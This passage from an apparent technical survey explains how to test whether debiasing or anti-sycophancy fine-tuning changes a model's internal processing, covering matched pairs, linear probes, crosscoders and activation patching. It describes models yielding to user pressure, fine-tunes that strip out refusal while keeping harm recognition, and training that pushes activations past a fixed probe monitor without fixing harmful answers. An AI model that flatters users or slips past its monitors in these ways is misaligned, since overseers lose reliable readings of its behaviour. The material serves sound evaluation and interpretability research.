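Differences in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. If fine-tuning changed the four differences to 0.40, −0.50, 0.30 and −0.20, the average effect would be zero, even though the name would still affect every applicant's score. For this reason, *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) also averages the sizes of the differences, ignoring their signs. In this example, that average rises from 0.30 to 0.35. The average size will rarely be zero even in a fair model, because any change of wording can move the score a little. The developer can estimate this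 background level by comparing pairs of names from the same group.

### Changes that should matter and changes that should not

Kim and Kim distinguish two kinds of controlled change. A concept-preserving change, such as giving an applicant for a nursing job a different name, alters surface details but not the right answer, so the output should stay the same. A concept-changing change, such as removing the applicant's required licence, alters the right answer, so the output should change to match.

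A model that rejects everyone ignores both. Fine-tuning can produce a milder version of this fault (the numbers are invented):

| Model | Effect of the name | Effect of the licence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.30 | 2.00 |
| Fine-tuned, first method | 0.02 | 1.90 |
| Fine-tuned, second method | 0.02 | 0.13 |

Both methods cut the name's effect by 93 per cent, but the second did so by making the model less responsive to everything.

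The first method produced a selective fix, which stops a model from following a misleading cue while it still follows a correct one. This is harder when the same cue is sometimes right. A model can ignore an applicant's name because it is never a good reason to reject them. But a user who objects to an answer may be wrong or may have noticed a real mistake, and the model has to tell which.

### Hiring decisions in simple and realistic settings

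Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used matched pairs to test anti-bias prompts. In one set of tests, they varied the names and pronouns on 111 real information technology résumés to signal race and gender, and asked models whether to interview the applicant. Each prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a long statement of fairness principles. They measured the difference in interview rates between the groups, averaged over the four instructions.

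In the simple setting, the racial difference was below 2 percentage points in all four open-weight models. The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With the same instructions, the difference in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. Adding details about Meta led to differences of 6 to 9 points in three leading commercial models of the time. These differences disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning first, but bias returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. The biases favoured Black and female applicants, even after the researchers deleted Meta's statements about diversity.

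Saturation probably explains part of the increase. Mistral accepted 87 per cent of applicants in the simple setting and 40 per cent in the realistic one, and a given shift in log-odds changes more decisions when the acceptance rate is closer to half. By a rough conversion, the gap between the groups grew from 0.18 to 0.46 in log-odds, a factor of about two and a half, compared with more than five in percentage points. The high acceptance rate in the simple setting had therefore concealed some bias, but the realistic details also seem to have made the bias stronger.

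### Overt and dialect prejudice

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues changed the writer's dialect instead of the applicant's name. They compared texts in African American English with texts in Standardized American English, without mentioning race. One dataset contained 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation. For every text, they measured how strongly a model associated the writer with adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy". They also asked models directly about African Americans.

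To see what training on human feedback had changed, they compared GPT-3.5, which had received it, with its predecessor GPT-3, which had not. They rated the adjectives each model produced from −2 (unfavourable) to 2 (favourable). When the models were asked directly about African Americans, the average rose from 0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. For speakers of African American English, it moved only from −1.15 to −1.03, which was not a significant change. The prejudice also affected decisions. In invented trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, models convicted 68.7 per cent of speakers of African American English and 62.1 per cent of speakers of the standard dialect.

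The comparison used nine prompts per model, too few to rule out a modest improvement for dialect, and the two models may differ in other ways. Still, the improvement was about seven times as large for direct questions as for dialect, which is what we would expect if the suppression was narrow. Hofmann and colleagues attribute the difference to common human feedback datasets, which they say had no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally.

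Kondapally and colleagues found that the prejudice persisted in three later models, LLaMA-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini. The models rated the same 2,019 pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. The bias generally grew when a model rated both versions side by side, and in DeepSeek-V3 the standardised effect was 52 per cent larger on average. Naming the dialects in the prompt often increased the bias in these side-by-side comparisons.

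The team then fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B to give both versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the standard version. When the model rated tweets separately, as in training, the effect shrank for half of the twelve traits. When it rated them side by side, the effect grew for eight. Training on counterfactual pairs therefore does not guarantee a general fix.

### Better scores without evidence of better processing

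In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether their method changed how a model processes social cues or only taught it to produce answers that score well. The method adapts five techniques psychologists use to reduce people's prejudice, such as taking another person's perspective. A model learns the steps through fine-tuning, sees them in an example, or uses them to revise its own answer. In the best cases, average bias fell to 2 per cent while the model answered 90 per cent of reasoning questions correctly. Training on gender bias also reduced bias on other dimensions by up to 14.8 points.

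Raj and colleagues take the preserved reasoning accuracy as indirect evidence against pure output suppression. It does count against the crudest form of suppression, since some rival methods achieved similarly low bias only with a sharp loss of reasoning accuracy, perhaps because they made models vague or prone to refusing. But the reasoning tests covered everyday cause and effect and school science. A model could answer these correctly and still have stopped using relevant facts about people. A more direct test would use two versions of a story about two people from different groups, with a different person responsible for a mistake in each version. The model's answer should change with the facts and stay the same when the people swap groups.

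### Resisting pressure and accepting evidence

For flattery, the two kinds of change are an objection without evidence and an objection with it. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured the response to both in four small open-weight models. A model first answered a question. In one condition, the user then proposed a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. In another, the user supplied a reference note with supporting evidence. The researchers calculated two rates:

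unsupported yielding = correct answers abandoned under pressure / answers correct at first

rational updating = wrong answers corrected after evidence / answers wrong at first

A good model has a low rate of yielding and a high rate of updating. Before any intervention, Llama-3.1-8B yielded in 70.5 per cent of cases and updated in 60.7 per cent, averaged over four datasets. Qwen3-8B yielded in only 17.1 per cent and updated in 53.7 per cent.

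Ma and colleagues then used preference training, which shows a model a better and a worse reply to the same prompt and makes the better one more likely. On a fact-checking dataset, training Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure reduced yielding by 32.9 points but also reduced updating by 53.7. This would have looked like a success if only yielding had been measured. Training the same model to accept evidence increased updating on a set of maths problems by 15.0 points but also increased yielding by 11.7. Training for both goals together helped, but each of the four models still failed to improve on both in at least one dataset.

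The trade-off does not always occur. On questions about obscure people and works, training Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure cut yielding by 41.9 points and raised updating by 9.6. The study also counts small losses as trade-offs, including one case in which updating rose by 5.0 points with one wording of the evidence and fell by 1.2 with another. Each rate also depends on which questions the model first gets right, so training can change the set of questions used to calculate it. The loss of 53.7 points is too large to dismiss on these grounds, but small changes are harder to interpret.

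How much a model should yield to a user's opinion is partly a matter of judgement. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) treats factual flattery as giving a user's belief more weight than its value as evidence justifies. On this view, a user's opinion usually deserves some weight, so a fix that reduces its influence to zero may go too far. All four models updated less often when the researchers presented the same reference note as the user's opinion instead of as a reference, which may be reasonable if users are less reliable than reference works. The paper finds that reducing flattery without deciding how much weight is appropriate makes models less responsive to context in general.

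### Training with a cue that is right half the time

If every misleading cue in the training data points to a wrong answer, a model can learn to do the opposite of what the cue suggests. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, designed a form of reinforcement learning to prevent this. They added claims such as "90% of people choose X" to exam questions and made X correct in exactly half of them. The model got a reward for a correct answer, plus a bonus if it had resisted a wrong majority. It got a penalty for following a wrong majority and no bonus for agreeing with a right one, so following the majority gave it no advantage.

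On exam subjects outside the training data, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B with a misleading majority rose from 70.1 to 83.3 per cent. That figure alone doesn't show that the majority's influence shrank, because the model may simply have become better at the questions. On 246 validation questions, its accuracy without any cue rose from 66.2 to 80.8 per cent. The effect of a cue is the difference in accuracy between a right cue and a wrong one on the same questions:

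| Cue | Right / wrong cue before training | Effect before | Right / wrong cue after training | Effect after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority opinion (used in training) | 71.3% / 63.3% | 8.0 points | 78.3% / 68.7% | 9.6 points |
| Claim of authority | 69.5% / 60.5% | 9.0 points | 89.4% / 74.0% | 15.4 points |
| Irrelevant distraction | 78.8% / 45.9% | 32.9 points | 81.7% / 73.9% | 7.8 points |

By this measure, only the influence of distractions clearly fell. The increases in the first two rows could be due to chance with only 246 questions, but neither row shows any sign of a reduction. The training made the model's choices more stable. With a wrong majority, it kept the answer it had given without a cue in 65.6 per cent of cases, up from 60.3. Some of that stability may come from less random variation in its answers rather than less influence from the majority.

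Even complete success would not be a fully selective fix. Wang and colleagues define their goal as an answer that does not depend on the cue, so a perfectly trained model would also ignore a majority that was usually right. Their method suits cues that should never count, such as an applicant's name. A model that should listen to good objections also needs training cases in which the content of an objection shows whether it is right. Gupta, Zhang and Jin test for this difference directly in their comparison of four consistency-training methods.

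### Editing the model's written reasoning

A model's written reasoning becomes part of the input from which it computes the answer, so researchers can edit the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. The résumé developer could miss bias by only reading the reasoning, as Karvonen and Marks show. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet selected Black and female applicants for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Changing the applicant's identity changed the decision for 63 résumés, and none of the written reasoning for these mentioned race or gender. In one pair, the model called the same government experience transferable for Tamika Williams and a weakness for Todd Baker.

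One kind of edit is to insert flawed steps into a model's reasoning. In *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) did this halfway through the reasoning of a small model, Qwen 3-4B, as it judged whether requests for music playlists were harmful or hateful. In easy cases, the model quickly disregarded the errors, which only briefly affected an internal measure of safety. In hard cases, the effect lasted for several steps. However, the researchers had defined hard cases as those in which inserted errors made the model's decisions worse, so the lasting effect is not independent evidence that those decisions depended on the reasoning. An ignored error is also ambiguous, because the model may never have used the text, or may have used it and corrected the mistake.

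Another edit is to cut the reasoning short. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studies a model that decides whether an assistant should speak up in a group conversation or stay silent. Cutting its reasoning off halfway changed 27.7 per cent of its decisions, and replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3 per cent. Without its usual reasoning, this model speaks up at almost every opportunity, and both edits pushed it towards that default. The 27.7 per cent may therefore overstate how many decisions depended on the content of the missing half.

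The filler controls for format by keeping the length of the reasoning but removing its content, so it measures the effect of the disruption alone. The 12.6-point difference between the two results is evidence that the first half of the original reasoning helped the model keep its decision. The effect is modest and varied between training runs. In three copies trained with the same reward for accuracy, the differences were 4.6, −7.0 and 11.0 points.

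The résumé developer could also swap reasoning between the two applications in a pair. Suppose changing the name shifts the log-odds by 0.30 when the model writes its own reasons for each applicant, but by only 0.10 when both applications carry the same written reasons. Then roughly two thirds of the effect comes from the name changing the written reasons, even if they never mention the name. The rest doesn't depend on a change in the reasons. If fine-tuning had changed only the tone of the reasons, the 0.10 shift would probably remain.

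### Imperfect pairs

All these calculations assume that the two inputs differ in only one relevant way, which is rarely true of real features. A first name can suggest class, age or religion as well as race, so a difference in results between two names is not necessarily an effect of race. The developer can use many names for each racial group, choose them so that each group suggests a similar range of class backgrounds, and check that the effect does not come from just a few names.

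Karvonen and Marks faced the same problem when they signalled race through membership of a college's alumni network. They paired Howard with Georgetown in Washington, and Morehouse with Emory in Atlanta, to keep region and academic standing similar. They acknowledge that the colleges might still differ in prestige or academic focus. Their best evidence that race mattered came from changing the models' internal representation of race, which reduced the bias.

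Closer matching can make a test less realistic. A tweet translated into another dialect keeps its meaning, but speakers of different dialects also tend to write about different subjects. Hofmann and colleagues therefore also tested tweets without matched meanings. They warn that matched texts alone can underestimate the harm, since two real applicants' social media posts will differ in content as well as dialect. Changing a qualification can also make an application contradict itself. If the developer deletes a nursing licence but leaves ten years of hospital work, the model may react to the contradiction instead of the missing licence.

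Even a perfectly matched pair of prompts does not show how the change between them produces its effect inside the model. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) asked two models whether the writer of a story about an ethical dilemma was in the wrong. When the prompt suggested that the writer was, accuracy fell from 72.3 to 62.5 per cent in a DeepSeek model and from 76.2 to 72.6 per cent in a Gemma model. The DeepSeek model explicitly acknowledged the suggestion in only 113 of 500 responses, and the Gemma model in only 4 of 500. The pairs established that the suggestion had an effect, but the researchers needed experiments on the activations to find out how. A substantial part of the influence passed through the wording of the question and through spaces, line breaks and punctuation.

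The same limit applies when the effect is zero. If changing the name doesn't affect the debiased résumé model's decision but changing the licence still does, the fix is selective for those pairs. The test doesn't show whether the path from the name to the decision is gone or blocked.

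## What can be read from the model's internal representations?

If something blocks the path from the applicant's name to the decision, the model should still hold information about the name somewhere before the block, and the résumé developer can search the activations for it. Word vectors, which are much simpler than a language model, provided the first clear demonstration of what such a search can find.

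### Debiased word vectors

A word vector is a fixed list of numbers that represents a word. Words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors, and older language software used them as its input. The vectors also pick up stereotypes from the text. One widely used set completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". Researchers measured a word's gender bias by comparing it with "he" and "she":

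bias(w) = w · (he − she)

Here w, he and she are vectors of length 1, and the dot product is large when two vectors point in a similar direction. A positive result means the word is closer to "he" than to "she", and a neutral word should score zero.

*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) re-examined two methods that had greatly reduced this measure. Bolukbasi and colleagues had edited vectors that were already trained. They computed a gender direction from ten pairs of male and female words, subtracted each neutral word's component along it, and made the neutral words equally close to both members of dozens of gendered pairs. Zhao and colleagues had trained new vectors with an objective that pushes gender information into the last number of each vector, which users can then delete. Both sets of vectors still did well on standard tests of word similarity.

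Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words with the strongest male bias and the 500 with the strongest female bias before debiasing. A clustering algorithm, given no gender labels, sorted the debiased vectors of these words into two groups. The groups matched the original bias with 92.5 per cent accuracy for the edited vectors and 85.6 per cent for the retrained ones, compared with about 50 per cent by chance. Gonen and Goldberg also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. It recovered the original bias with 88.9 per cent accuracy from the edited vectors and 96.5 per cent from the retrained ones, compared with just over 98 per cent without debiasing.

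The bias measure missed all this because it compares each word only with "he" and "she". Both methods changed that relationship but left most words about as close to one another as before. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Both methods also targeted the measure, or something very like it, so a good score was almost guaranteed.

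The clusters don't prove that the vectors represent gender itself. The words with the strongest female bias included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and those with the strongest male bias included "rookie" and "training camp", so an algorithm could partly succeed by separating clothing and family from sport. Still, Gonen and Goldberg point out that a résumé classifier trained on biased records could learn to favour men through such words, even if it never saw an applicant's gender.

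### Linear probes and their controls

In a language model, researchers usually look for such information with a linear probe:

z(h) = w · h + b

Here h is the model's activations at one layer and one token, and w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples. Training adjusts them until z is positive for one class and negative for the other. The résumé developer could record activations at the last token of each application, train a probe to predict the racial group the name suggests, and test it on names left out of the training data. Researchers often report the result as AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a random member of one class a higher score than a random member of the other. AUROC ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation.

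Because the probe is trained, it may succeed without finding anything the model represents. If each activation has 4,000 numbers and the developer has 200 applications, a linear probe can almost always separate any two groups of applications perfectly, even groups chosen by coin toss. Testing on new examples catches this error, but it may miss a probe that has memorised which names belong to which group.

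Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to measure how well a probe can memorise. The developer gives each name a random label that stays the same in every application, and trains an identical probe to predict it. The probe can succeed only by memorising names. In an invented example, a complex probe predicts racial group with 96 per cent accuracy and random labels with 91 per cent, while a simple probe scores 93 and 54 per cent. The simple probe is better evidence that the activations represent racial group, despite its slightly lower accuracy, because it does much worse on the random labels.

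A network with the same architecture but random weights provides another baseline. Its activations still depend on the words in the input, so a probe can often recover a good deal from them. A classifier given only the text is a simpler baseline. If it predicts the applicant's group as well as the probe does, the probe may be detecting only that the name appears in the application.

Researchers can also remove what the probe reads and see whether behaviour changes:

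h′ = h − (w · h / w · w) w

After this subtraction, the probe gives every application the same score. If the model's decisions stay the same, they probably did not depend on that direction. They could still depend on the same information stored elsewhere, as the word vectors show. The developer should therefore train a new probe after the removal and repeat the procedure until new probes can no longer detect the information.

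### Is the probe needed?

*ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) proposes four checks before anyone claims that an internal signal helps with safety. The first two test whether the model's output or the input text already provides the same information. The third tests whether the signal remains when the prompt doesn't ask the model for a verdict. The fourth tests whether the signal works in actual use, taking into account how serious different mistakes are.

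A probe can perfectly separate permitted from forbidden requests without improving the decisions based on its scores. In one experiment, an assistant received requests to read, delete or otherwise handle files, with or without permission. A fixed policy blocked the 10 per cent of requests with the highest risk scores and sent the next 10 per cent for review. A probe on Qwen2.5-7B separated the permitted requests from the forbidden ones with an AUROC of 1, but the policy's average loss with this probe was 3.33, slightly worse than the 3.18 it achieved with scores based only on the type of action requested. The probe gave no extra weight to forbidden deletions, which do more harm than forbidden reads.

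Multiplying the probe's score by the severity of the action cut the loss to 2.16. But multiplying the model's preference for answering "block" over "allow" by severity cut it to 1.74, almost exactly the lowest loss possible under this policy, so the probe was unnecessary. Erramilli added this comparison after seeing the first results, so it is less reliable than the planned ones.

In another experiment, using the model's activations did improve detection of programs with hidden backdoors. A probe on activations from a neutral prompt reached an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.87 for a text classifier and 0.83 for a classifier based on the model's own suspicion ratings. But the neutral prompt was best only for that model. In Gemma 2 and Qwen3.5, a probe did better when the prompt asked for a verdict. A developer therefore can't assume that a probing method that worked on one model is the best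 choice for another.

The résumé developer's probe for racial group would fail the second check because the applicant's name is in the text. The probe would predict racial group from the original model, the debiased model and probably simple word counts. To learn about the debiasing, the developer needs to probe for something less obvious than the name.

### What a probe cannot establish

A successful probe shows that information is available at one point in the model, but not that any later computation uses it. A probe can also fail when the information is present, because the information may be in another layer or at another token, the probe may have been trained on too few examples, or a linear boundary may not separate the classes.

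Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, gives an example in which the information stayed readable but the behaviour changed. The study compared 14 model configurations, including several whose users had stripped out safety training. It measured activations on 16 pairs of similar requests, such as how to build an explosive device and how to build a birdhouse. The separation between harmful and harmless requests is

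separation = (mean for harmful − mean for harmless) / pooled standard deviation

where both means are positions along the line that joins the centres of the two groups. The study also compared the direction of this line with the corresponding direction in the unmodified model. A cosine similarity of 1 means that the direction is unchanged, and 0 means that the two are at right angles.

| Change to safety training | Example | Separation | Similarity of direction |
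|---|---|---|---|
| Absent or trained away | Base models and Dolphin models | 0.5 to 1.4 | Not needed for detection |
| Refusal direction deleted, groups closer together | A Llama 3.1 model | 3.3 | 0.30 |
| Refusal direction deleted, groups still apart | A Gemma 2 model | 4.5 | 0.84 |
| Fine-tuned to comply | DarkIdol, based on Llama 3.1 | 5.5 | Preserved |

DarkIdol still distinguished harmful from harmless requests about as clearly as ordinary safety-trained models do, but it complied with 97 per cent of harmful requests. Fine-tuning had left the recognition of harm in place but broken its connection to refusal. Debiasing could similarly leave the model's representation of the applicant's group intact but stop it from affecting the decision, so an intact representation doesn't prove that debiasing failed.

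The classification is tentative. Only one model represents the last row, and the Gemma model's similarity of 0.84 is above the 0.8 that Messenger requires for an unchanged direction. The study used the same 16 pairs to find each direction and to measure separation along it, which inflates the measured separation. The typical confidence interval was 3.4 units wide, more than the difference between the Llama and DarkIdol examples. When Messenger held out each of the 14 models in turn and set the thresholds on the other 13, the thresholds classified 10 of the held-out models correctly.

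### Flattery before and after alignment training

In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used probing to study whether a model's tendency to follow misleading cues comes from its initial training on general text or from its later alignment training. They tested five families of open models with seven kinds of cue, including a user's suggestion of a wrong answer and a fake earlier answer attributed to the model.

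For each question that a model answered correctly without the cue, they recorded whether it kept its answer or switched to the one the cue suggested. The probe's direction was the difference between the average activations in the two cases:

d = mean(h when the model switched) − mean(h when it kept its answer)

When the direction was found on some datasets and tested on another, its average AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.82, depending on the model, compared with about 0.5 for random directions. Subtracting the direction from the activations also restored 7 to 20 per cent of the answers that the cues had changed, compared with less than 5 per cent for a random direction.

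In four of the five families, the base model, which has had only the initial training, switched at most 4 per cent as often as the aligned version, so there were too few cases to train a probe. Gupta and colleagues therefore used labels from the aligned model. They gave the base model the same prompts and tested whether its activations could distinguish those on which the aligned model switched from those on which it did not.

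Such a probe might succeed only because aligned models switch answers on harder questions, so the researchers repeated the test without the cue. For a user's explicit suggestion, the base models' average AUROC was 0.70 with the cue and 0.54 without it. For five other cues, the averages were nearly the same, at 0.54 and 0.52. Most of the susceptibility therefore seems to come from alignment training. OLMo-2, whose developers released intermediate versions, switched answers on 5.3 per cent of questions before supervised fine-tuning and 57.7 per cent after it.

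Gupta and colleagues estimate that alignment training strengthens the internal signal three- to fivefold. But their estimate compares aligned models' advantage over random directions with base models' advantage over prompts without cues, and only the base models' figure excludes the effect of hard questions. The difference was more modest for explicit suggestions, where AUROC was 0.83 in aligned models and 0.70 in base models.

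*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found less change when it compared individual attention heads in the base and aligned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The ten strongest heads had an average effect of 0.118 in the base version and 0.117 in the aligned version. That study presented the wrong answer as a statement of fact, because base models are not trained for conversation. The two results may be compatible, because both versions could have a mechanism for picking up a stated answer, and alignment training could change how often it determines the reply.

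The résumé developer can also take labels from the original model. They would record how much each applicant's name lowered that model's score, then train a probe on the debiased model's activations to predict which applications had the largest penalties. A control would use the same applications without names. If the probe succeeds only when the names are present, the debiased model may still carry out part of the old computation. A text-only classifier is again a necessary baseline, but predicting the penalty is harder than detecting a name.

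A negative result would be weaker evidence. Gupta and colleagues studied models that answered immediately with a single letter. In a pilot with models that reasoned in writing first, the corresponding direction was much weaker and mostly unrelated to the one for immediate answers. Someone who applied the original probe to a reasoning model could wrongly conclude that the bias was gone.

### Comparing two models with a crosscoder

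Researchers can only use a probe to find a property they already thought to look for, but with model diffing they can search for changes without naming them first. One tool for model diffing is a crosscoder, a small network that describes the activations of two models using one shared list of features.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, used one to compare the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They ran both on the same text and recorded the activations at the middle layer. The crosscoder's encoder turns each pair of activations into thousands of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. Two decoders then use the same strengths to rebuild the activations of each model:

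h_base ≈ Σ f_j × d_j,base + b_base

h_chat ≈ Σ f_j × d_j,chat + b_chat

Here f_j is the strength of feature j, the vectors d_j are what that feature adds to each model's activations, and the b terms are constants. Training makes the rebuilt activations as accurate as possible while keeping the number of active features small.

If a feature matters to only one model, its vector for the other should shrink to nothing. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two vectors:

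Δ = ½ × (1 + (|d_chat| − |d_base|) / max(|d_chat|, |d_base|))

Δ is 0.5 when the lengths are equal. Minder and colleagues label a feature as new in the chat model if Δ is above 0.9 and as present only in the base model if Δ is below 0.1. For example, a feature with a length of 2.0 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model has a Δ of 0.975, so they would label it as new.

Two artefacts can make a feature that both models share look new. The original training method penalises long vectors, so it can shrink a feature's vector to zero in the model where the feature is weak but still present. The crosscoder may also rebuild the same information in the base model from a combination of other features. To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues measured how well each supposedly new feature could explain the base model's activations when they scaled it freely. Most of the 3,176 features that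 the original method had labelled as new failed this check.

The BatchTopK training method instead keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text and has no penalty on length. Nearly all the features it identified as new passed. The researchers then added features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. For the first few words of an answer, the half of the features with the highest Δ closed 50 per cent of the gap between the two models' predictions, and the other half closed 6 per cent. With the original method, ranking features by Δ was not useful. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, warns that differences found this way depend on how the crosscoder was trained as well as on the models.

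For the résumé developer, the features present only in the original model are the most interesting, because they are candidates for what the debiasing removed. Minder and colleagues left these largely unexplored. The shrinkage artefact should apply to them in reverse. If fine-tuning cut the effect of a name from 0.30 to 0.02, a crosscoder with the original penalty might reduce the weakened feature to zero, making suppression look like removal. Even the better method can't distinguish a feature that training created from an existing one that now responds to different inputs.

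Crosscoders can also miss small changes. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) argue that narrow fine-tuning affects so little of the activations that a standard crosscoder uses its limited features to represent what the models share. They reserved 80 per cent of the features for differences and added a training objective to predict them. In all ten of their model organisms, they found features that, when adjusted, changed the trained behaviour.

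In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserved separate features for each model. On artificial data where the real differences were known, this method found more of them but usually also produced more false ones. They consider this worthwhile for safety audits, where missing a dangerous difference is worse than investigating a harmless one. For a developer who wants to show that a particular mechanism changed, avoiding false differences matters more, because one could support a claim that isn't true.

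### Why a difference needs a control model

Narrow fine-tuning leaves traces in a model's activations even on unrelated text, so researchers can easily find a difference that has little to do with the mechanism they care about. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, an automated investigator with access to these traces identified the general aim of the training in 91 per cent of the model organisms.

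To test what the traces did, the researchers also replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the direction of the trace with the original model's. This worsened predictions on the fine-tuning data in all three models tested and improved predictions on ordinary text in two of them. The traces therefore seem to be a form of overfitting, in which the model is always slightly biased towards its training subject. Broad chat training left little or no trace, although it changes a model's behaviour far more than training on a few false facts about baking does.

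To find what is specific to the debiasing, the résumé developer needs a control model, a copy of the original trained for just as long on unrelated data. The developer then compares two differences:

specific change = (debiased − original) − (control − original)

The original model cancels out, leaving the average difference between the debiased model and the control. Any general effect of further training should appear in both models and so cancel out too. A second control, trained on hiring texts that teach nothing about fairness, would also account for the effect of training on texts about hiring. The developer should train several copies of each model with different seeds. Barez and colleagues warn that features drift during training, which can produce false positives in model diffing.

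A control also guards against errors by the person or tool interpreting the difference. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that turns activation differences into sentences, and applies it to a set of models, each with its own target word. In one family of models, "book" appeared in 40 per cent of the descriptions of models with other target words, so a description that mentioned books was poor evidence that a model's training had involved them. The high score for detecting "book" was partly due to how often the method produced the word regardless of the target.

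Some differences may have no effect on the output. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) addresses this by multiplying the difference by a matrix that estimates how a shift at one layer changes the final activations. The result indicates which words the shift would make more likely. Because the matrix is an approximation, these predictions still need to be tested directly.

### What a probe is worth after training has used it

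If a probe can detect a fault, a developer might train the model until the probe no longer finds it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tried this on harmful answers and on dishonesty. For a single probe, each token of an answer adds a penalty:

penalty = max(0, 1 + z(h))

A positive z indicates harmful or dishonest text. The penalty falls to zero once z drops to −1, which leaves a margin on the safe side of the boundary. A second term in the objective discourages changes to the model's ordinary answers.

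When the researchers kept the probe fixed, the penalty fell to zero but the models kept giving harmful answers, and their harmfulness score stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training had moved the activations across the probe's boundary without changing the behaviour. A fixed probe that was used as a training target is therefore no better than a saturated benchmark, because it would give a good reading whether or not the fault was gone.

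The results were much better when the researchers kept updating the probe on the current model's activations. Harmful answers became much less common. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, honesty rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of them, with little or no loss of general ability. The improvement on harmful requests also persisted under an attack that deletes the refusal direction. It raised the harmfulness score of an ordinary safety-trained Llama model from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed the scores of the probe-trained models by at most 0.07.

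The models did not always improve in the intended way. They explicitly refused at most 1 per cent of harmful requests. One model answered a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas, and many other answers were broken text. The penalty discouraged certain activations but did not specify what a good answer would be.

After training, the researchers fitted new linear probes. These detected harmful text with an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the two models before training. Dishonesty was also as easy to detect as before. The paper concludes that training against probes need not prevent later monitoring. This is encouraging, but the main test used prepared examples of harmful and harmless answers, so it shows that the models can still tell the two kinds of text apart, as DarkIdol could. A monitor must also recognise misconduct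 in the model's own answers, and training may have changed what those answers look like.

The résumé developer should therefore keep some probes, and their data, out of training. They should also avoid using these probes to choose between models, since that would spoil them as evidence, just as it would spoil a hidden test. After the final choice, they can fit new probes to the original, control and debiased models in the same way. If the debiased model's activations still predict the old name penalties but the control-task probe and the text-only classifier fail, the developer can remove or strengthen a specific direction and check whether any decision changes.

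## What does intervening on the internals show?

To find out whether the debiased model still uses the information a probe can read, the résumé developer has to change the activations while the model runs and see whether its decision changes.

### Ablation, patching and swaps

Ablation removes a component's contribution. The developer runs the model on an application, replaces one attention head's output with something uninformative, and lets the later layers finish the computation. The replacement can be zero, the head's average output over many applications, or its output on an unrelated application. If the applicant's name now has less effect on the score, the head helped carry that effect.

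Activation patching replaces a component's output with the output it produced on another chosen input. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example. Researchers run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the output of one component. They then run the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored output inserted. If the model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably helps to recall where landmarks are.

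For the five heads in layers 14 and 15 that the developer suspects, the steps are:

1. Run the model on an application with a name common among white Americans, and store the outputs of the five heads.
2. Run it on the same application with a name common among Black Americans, and record the score.
3. Repeat the second run with the stored outputs inserted at the same positions in the text, and record the new score.

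The two names should have the same number of tokens, or the positions will not line up.

After fine-tuning, the developer has two models with the same architecture, so they can also swap parts between them. They can run both models on the same application and insert the original heads' outputs into the debiased model, or they can insert the original weights, for instance all those in layers 14 and 15. Swapped outputs reflect everything the original model computed up to that point, whereas swapped weights act on the outputs of the debiased model's earlier layers.

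### The share of an effect

Barez and colleagues give a formula for the share of an effect that passes through a component:

share = (M_patched − M_receiver) / (M_source − M_receiver)

M is the model's score. The source is the run that supplies the activations, and the receiver is the run that gets them, scored before the patch. A share of 1 means the patch transfers the whole score difference between the two runs, and 0 means it transfers none.

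In the earlier table of four applications, the first had log-odds of 2.10 under one name and 1.70 under the other. Suppose patching the five heads raises the lower figure to 2.02. The share is (2.02 − 1.70) / (2.10 − 1.70), or 0.32 / 0.40, so 80 per cent of the name's effect on this application passes through those heads.

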